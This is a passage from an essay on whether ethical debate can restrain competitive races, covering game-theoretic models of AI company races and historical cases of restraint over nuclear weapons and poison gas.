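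Trust matters in the second table because both companies will still race if each expects the other to. Compared with racing, being careful gains a company 6 if its rival is careful and loses it 24 if its rival races, so it should be careful only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be. This threshold is 24 divided by the expected loss from disaster. If the companies put the chance of disaster at 24 percent, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

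But persuading only one company achieves nothing in this example. If A puts the risk at 15 percent and B still puts it at 5, B will race regardless, and A will race because it knows that. Both have to be convinced, and each has to know that the other is. Public debate can help, since an executive who admits to being afraid gives rivals some evidence of it. The evidence is weak, because a company that secretly plans to race also gains from making its rival careful. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need both a shared understanding of the danger and some way to verify each other's conduct.

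Real rivals also choose repeatedly between racing and caution, so they can punish each other. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, each side threatens to race forever if the other races once. This threat can keep both sides careful if general AI is probably many rounds away and steady caution is better for them than steady racing in the meantime. The threat weakens as general AI gets closer, because each side has less to lose from future punishment.

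### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can be partly careful. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 and has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, but cutting corners can easily decide it when µ is low.

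A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 would each choose 0.5, and the race would have a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

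The teams stop there because cutting safety further brings no net gain. If one team cuts its safety by another 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI succeeds half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to succeed, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 percent.

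The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Enmity is also the quantity most open to ethical argument, since people can debate whether a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

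More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago, supports the usual answer with a different model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to general AI, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the AI's arrival. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AI might cause an existential catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources,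 a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to be catastrophic.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" and argues that well-designed legal liability could deter firms from deploying unsafe AI. Firms in these models keep racing because they might survive and collect the prize, a chance that the countries in Grace's suicide race don't have.

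Unilateral restraint looks more promising in the Chicago model than in the override argument. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. The model also implies that limiting companies' computing power won't necessarily make them safer. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety.

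Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, players compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, and everyone's survival is at stake if it passes some unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, so an ethical debate that persuaded everyone else might have no effect.

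Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) finds that competing firms may rush to deploy when moving first gives them an advantage, but may also delay so that they can learn from a rival's experiments. Whether more competition makes AI less safe therefore depends on what competitors can learn from each other and what they lose when another firm causes a disaster.

### Knowing where the rival stands

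In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. This apparent argument against openness between AI companies depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, with no chance to respond to what a rival then does.

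Openness helps firms hold back when they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, pacing cannot last and the firms race. At intermediate risk, either mutual racing or mutual pacing can last, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, pacing can still last, but racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium.

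The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared at all about society's losses. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once capability passes safety, raising the speed of safety research from half to three quarters of the firms' top speed halves the level of risk needed to sustain pacing.

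Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, could shorten this delay. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a different model, finds that quicker detection can also give each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When firms have too little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium in that model ends in disaster. With more trust, they may stop at once or keep racing until disaster, depending on what each expects.

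*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a different account of which competitors are dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they can wait, deploy a weaker version or deploy the most powerful version they can build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is between 0 and −1 depending on the enmity between the states, and a disaster gives both states −1.

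In this model, a close race can be safer. When enmity is high, a trailing state with a decent chance of winning with what it already has will deploy the technology before understanding it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A state with little hope of winning tends to hold back, so the danger is greatest when the trailing state is frustrated but still has a chance.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows how a safety improvement can backfire. In one example with low enmity, two states can refrain from using their most powerful versions of the technology if each use carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. Below about 17 percent, both always use them. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though further improvements would reduce the danger. Campaigners who win a modest safety improvement may therefore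 make things worse if the danger had been deterring states from using the technology.

### An experiment with 338 people

People do not always behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

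Unsafe also earned more points than Safe, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, and the two split the prize if they tied.

After the race, a player who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect roughly 61 points with the 10 percent maximum, 27 with the 60 percent maximum and 7 with the 90 percent maximum. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a consistently Safe rival could expect about 99 points even with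 the 90 percent maximum, because they would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a 90 percent maximum as with a 60 percent maximum, and a separate test of how much risk they liked to take did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the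 analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step of lead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

A simulation reproduced the broad pattern with four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copied the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Simulated players tended to adopt whichever strategies earned more. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, starting with Unsafe and then copying did best, and at 90 percent, starting with Safe and then copying did. The closest match to the real players also required a lot of random behaviour. Because there were only three risk levels to match, the fit is modest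 evidence that people used these strategies.

Companies can copy each other's restraint as well as their recklessness, which gives a company some reason to show restraint first. The experiment did not test whether ethical debate could persuade a company to do so. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so cutting corners did not endanger others. Every player also faced a competitor, so the results cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one.

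### Where the payoffs come from

Ethical debate is partly about what the payoffs should be, but the models take the payoffs as given. Armstrong and colleagues can calculate what lower enmity would do, but not whether a speech, a treaty negotiation or an accident would lower it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, though governments often disagree about these. Even if a model shows that a change of mind would be enough to stop a race, that change may still be unlikely.

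The models also treat each company or state as a single decision-maker. Suppose a company's safety researchers put the risk of disaster at 15 percent and its executives put it at 5 percent. The researchers then face a stag hunt and the executives a prisoner's dilemma, so the company's choice depends on who decides. A campaign that gave the researchers a veto could change the company's behaviour without altering anyone's estimate of the risk.

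## Nuclear weapons: objections overruled, then limits agreed

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could not veto what the American government did with it. Some of them asked it to hold back in 1945, and others did the same in 1949, when the next step was the hydrogen bomb. Both requests failed. But by 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in the open air and agreed to stop new countries from getting the bomb. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

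### The Franck Report

The American project began as a race with Germany, whose scientists had discovered nuclear fission. The German programme never got far, and Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. Work continued even though the rival that had justified the project was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost nobody followed him.

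In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory advised the government against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Their case, set out in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), was mostly strategic. They expected that Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, and that a larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. They argued that only an international agreement could do that, and that a country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted to abolish it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, America could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

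The Franck Report also offered an argument for readers who thought an international agreement was impossible. It said the arms race would start in earnest the morning after the world learned that the bomb worked, so America should delay revealing it and use the time to extend its lead. Someone who accepted every premise of the argument that competition overrides ethical objections could still have agreed with this.

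The government did not follow the Franck Report's advice. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's article *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that America should use it as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific advisers, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, also found the report unpersuasive, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

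Franck and colleagues had estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Their foresight made no difference because they wrote in secret, when the bomb was almost ready, to officials trying to end a war. They could not appeal to voters, and Manhattan Project officials inked out some of their sentences even in the copies kept in government files.

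### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The bombing of Hiroshima made the debate public. Scientists founded organisations to campaign for international control of atomic energy, and within months such control was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that nobody made such radical proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s. A plan that Oppenheimer helped to write in March 1946 would have transferred every uranium mine in the world, and every plant that could help to make a bomb, to a United Nations authority.

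President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch toughened it before presenting it. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
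| Punishment for cheating | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Great-power veto | Abolished in atomic matters | Kept |

The Soviet Union objected to the order of the stages. It would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories while America went on making bombs, and the information could have guided an American attack. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, sympathised. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, America's ignorance of their scientific progress and its ignorance of their uranium, and America wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviets also expected America and its allies to dominate any United Nations authority.

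American officials would not disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. They had sent most of their soldiers home and counted on the bomb to deter an invasion of Europe. Many also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency. Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it had one.

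Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The Soviet government would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat. Stalin was set on having his own bomb, and by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The plan died in December 1946, when ten countries voted for it but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but what they know fits this conclusion. The premise that rivals could not verify an agreement was close to true in 1946.

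The scientists had more success at home. The armed forces supported a bill that would have given them a large say over atomic energy, and most of the atomic scientists fought it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Debate therefore influenced who controlled the technology, even when it could not stop anyone from building it. Civilian control did not require America to give up any of its lead. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that American scientists put far more energy into this fight in 1946 than into studying the plans for international control.

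### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 led some American scientists and officials to call for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on 29 and 30 October. It thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The bomb could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb and could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would inevitably kill vast numbers of civilians. No member supported developing it with high priority. The same report recommended making more atomic explosive and designing atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members'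 position was not pacifist.

The members disagreed about what America should promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that a super bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They doubted that an American programme would deter the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb, and thought America could answer one with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, America could set an example and place some limit on total war.

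Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But while the majority proposed unilateral restraint, Fermi and Rabi wanted America to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably be able to detect a test from a distance, as America had just done with the Soviet atomic test. This form of verification avoided the main obstacle to the Baruch Plan.

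Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb. In the usual account of the meeting, which lasted about seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. His advisers said they could, and he replied that in that case America had no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

Truman's question was reasonable, but it did not settle the matter, because the committee had already allowed for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and had argued that America would be safe without one of its own. Refuting that argument required showing that atomic bombs would not deter the Soviet Union. Instead, the discussion ended because a rival could build the weapon.

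America tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that got part of its energy from fusion. In November 1955, it tested a hydrogen bomb of the more powerful type, which Zaidi and Dafoe count as its first.

The physicist Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government declassified the committee's report, he judged the committee basically correct and argued that America could have waited safely. In November 1952 America tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 0.5 megatons, more powerful than the bomb the Soviet Union tested the following August. If America had begun serious work on a hydrogen bomb only after that Soviet test, it could still have had one at about the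 same time as the Soviet Union.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and other Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued the work in either case. Sakharov had been working on the bomb since 1948, well before Truman's decision.

York and Sakharov can both be right. Sakharov's evidence counts heavily against the majority's hope that America could lead by example, and against the prospects of a pledge while Stalin lived, but it does not show that waiting would have endangered America. But York knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which nobody in Washington could have known in January 1950. The majority had also thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, and the Soviets had it in six years.

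Technical doubts had made the moral objection easier to hold. The design that the committee considered in 1949 did not work. When Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, Oppenheimer called it "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against going ahead. At a hearing on his loyalty in 1954, a government lawyer still questioned him about his earlier opposition and the words "should never be produced", as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* recorded. Oppenheimer said that the opposition could not have been permanent and unqualified, but admitted that the text opposed the programme itself. The government took away his security clearance, and other scientists could see what an adviser risked by objecting.

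### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The debate had until then been about a possible future war, but now the tests themselves were harming people in peacetime.

Strontium-90, a substance in fallout, behaves like calcium in the body. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and families sent in about 300,000. The first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s as testing increased. Meanwhile, the chemist Linus Pauling had gathered signatures from more than 9,000 scientists against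 testing, and large protests took place in Britain, Japan and the United States.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The main disagreement was over underground testing. Neither side could always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. By 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three.

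In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Other countries could detect these tests from far away, so the ban needed no inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had pointed to the same advantage in 1949. Underground tests remained legal, and America carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

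So the treaty protected people from fallout without stopping the arms race. It mainly changed the safeguards, one of the five things a debate can change. It also made some large weapons harder to develop, which is one reason Teller testified against it, but the laboratories could do most of their work underground.

Lawrence Wittner, a leading historian of the disarmament movement, gives protesters much of the credit. In *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, he uses the private records of governments and campaigners, and finds officials complaining that public opinion limited what they could do. He quotes President Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than hydrogen bombs in forcing America to follow certain policies.

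Sceptics credit the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, and the leaders' shared wish to make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. President Kennedy was especially worried about China. These motives probably explain much of the 1963 agreement, but they cannot explain why testing stopped in 1958, four years before the crisis, when Eisenhower's weapons advisers wanted to continue. The movement's influence is easiest to see in that halt. The movement probably also helped to keep the idea of a test ban alive until the two leaders had their own reasons to accept one.

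Wittner's larger claim, that the movement helped to prevent nuclear war, is much harder to establish. The historian John Lewis Gaddis explained the long peace between the superpowers mainly by the balance of power and the fear of nuclear retaliation, which would have existed without the movement.

### Countries that gave up the bomb

Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine. Several countries that could have built a bomb, or had started to, decided against it.

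Their reasons varied. Sweden had a serious programme in the 1950s, and the public argued about it for years. The governing party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb, public support fell, and the government let the programme lapse. It also mattered that the armed forces had other uses for the money and that Swedish leaders expected America to help them in a war. Taiwan and South Korea stopped mainly because America, which protected them, insisted. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, when Soviet and Cuban forces were no longer a threat and the white government was preparing to give up power. Ethical debate played a visible part in Sweden's decision and little part in the others.

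The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Ireland had first promoted a decade earlier, turned such decisions into a general rule. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear materials, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Most governments accepted inspections, which had been unthinkable for Stalin. A country with no bomb programme has less to hide, and it gains from knowing that its neighbours have none either.

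The treaty came about largely because the two superpowers wanted it. They gave up nothing they already had, and the treaty kept others from catching up. Non-nuclear countries have complained about this inequality ever since, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined and later left. But in the countries that stayed out of the race, restraint has affected whether they build nuclear weapons at all. Neither Franck nor Oppenheimer had managed to change that in America.

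### Why nobody has used one since 1945

In his speech introducing *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that the terror created by weapons had never stopped people from using them. Nuclear weapons have so far been an exception. The simplest explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation.

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain why America refrained from using nuclear weapons, because it did so even against enemies that had none. It lost a war in Vietnam without using them, and it didn't use them against Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald thinks a taboo developed after 1945, partly through the work of the peace movement and non-nuclear countries, and that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as something a civilised state does not use.

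Deterrence and practical considerations can explain some of these cases. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese allies, and a group of American scientists who studied the question in 1966 concluded that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage there. In 1991 America was winning easily without them. The years before 1949 are harder to explain, because no enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for America to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that America did not attack because the public was tired of war, officials overestimated their lead and Soviet troops would probably have overrun Europe. But some policymakers also thought that starting such a war would betray American principles.

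The best evidence for the taboo on atomic weapons comes from officials who disliked it, since people seldom complain about a constraint they do not feel. In March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in a private meeting that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo. They wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon and believed that public feeling was stopping them.

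Surveys suggest that the American public is less averse to using nuclear weapons than this history implies. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was making a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

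In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war in which America could either invade Iran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent when it would kill two million.

Survey respondents don't have to give the order, and a real president would also hear from allies, generals and lawyers. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that public outrage would reliably stop a president who believed nuclear weapons would save American lives. If a taboo exists, it depends more on leaders and the people around them than on the public. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, while the taboo does more to explain restraint towards countries that cannot retaliate.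 In those cases, debate has helped to limit how states use nuclear weapons.

### The limits in 2026

Debate had the least effect on when the weapons arrived. The argument over the hydrogen bomb lasted three months, and then the work went ahead. Debate also did not stop the superpowers from building up their arsenals, which grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Treaties began to cap those arsenals in the 1970s, but the last of the caps has now ended.

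New START, which America and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in force, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, after those months had passed, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that the Kremlin's spokesman had said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

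Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

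The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. Their review conference ended in May 2026 without a joint statement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the deadlock largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. America insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Stalin's government feared in 1946 that opening its sites to inspectors would make them easier to attack, and the attacks on Iran may give other governments the same worry.

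The 1963 test ban has no expiry date, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent in 1995. New START did have an expiry date, and governments that no longer trusted each other did not extend or replace it.

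## Gas, germs, blinding lasers and landmines: when rivals kept to bans

The nuclear powers limited their weapons but kept them. Governments agreed to ban several other weapons outright, beginning with poison gas in 1899. Germany got round that ban within sixteen years, yet Germany and Britain later fought all of the Second World War without using gas on each other's troops. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and broke it on an enormous scale.

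### Poison gas from The Hague to Geneva

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, the main European powers promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it lapsed if an outsider joined either side. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed to the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. Alfred Mahan, a naval officer and American delegate, refused to sign. He argued that choking men with gas was no crueller than drowning them by sinking their ship.

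On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Germany could claim to have kept to the wording of the declaration because a cylinder is not a projectile. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Britain retaliated with gas that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the declaration clearly did forbid. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

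The 1899 promise had failed, but it made the next one easier. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on using it first. Price and Tannenwald think the other delegates accepted this because it seemed only to repeat earlier bans and did not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but governments reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which also covered bacteriological weapons.

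The people who wanted to keep gas helped bring about the ban. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies and the armies' gas departments campaigned for protective tariffs and bigger budgets by wildly exaggerating the threat of future gas attacks. Opponents of gas were spreading the same fears, so hardly anyone contradicted the claims. Many people concluded that governments should ban gas rather than prepare for it.

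The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture or storage. Many governments also reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. When the Senate debated it in the 1920s, Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force American soldiers to stab and shoot people they could have blinded with gas for an hour and disarmed.

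### Why gas stayed off the European battlefield

Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's army. Germany did use poison gas to murder millions of Jews and other prisoners, so a general concern for human life cannot explain its restraint in battle.

According to Price and Tannenwald, historians usually give three reasons for the restraint on gas in the Second World War: each side warned the other that it would retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to fight with it. Price and Tannenwald argue that the moral objection, which many writers treat as secondary to deterrence, helps explain the other two. Armies were unprepared partly because law and public disgust had kept gas from becoming a normal weapon. Both sides also burned each other's cities from the air even though retaliation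 was certain, so it is not obvious why fear of retaliation should have prevented the use of gas.

Their second point is persuasive. Deterrence works better if both sides know exactly what will provoke a response. Nobody had drawn a clear line between bombing a factory and bombing the streets around it, and each raid served as an excuse for a larger one. The first use of gas, in any amount, would have crossed a line that earlier moral and legal argument had drawn and that everyone recognised.

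But moral feeling did little to restrain some of the people in charge. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill told his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany and to leave morality out of it. They advised against using gas because it would invite retaliation and bring no decisive advantage.

Gas also has military drawbacks. The wind can blow it back, and masks protect troops against it. Price and Tannenwald answer that military planners have often judged it useful anyway. Their example is the Pacific islands, where gas could have killed Japanese soldiers dug into tunnels while sparing American lives. George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff, suggested using it there in May 1945. By then President Roosevelt, who had promised in 1943 that America would not use gas first, was dead. The war ended in August, before anyone had to decide.

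If fear of retaliation explains why armies hold back, gas should appear mainly in wars where the victim cannot reply.

| War | Could the other side reply with gas? | Gas on the battlefield? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| America against Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly, by the end | No |
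| America against North Korea and China, 1950–53 | Only with Soviet help | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Not at first | Yes |
| Syria's government against rebels, from 2013 | Hardly | Yes |

Deterrence is consistent with five of the seven cases. The two exceptions, America's wars against Japan and in Korea, are the best evidence that something other than deterrence restrained at least one powerful country. Price and Tannenwald add other exceptions, including France's wars in Indochina and Algeria. America did use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but said the Protocol did not cover them.

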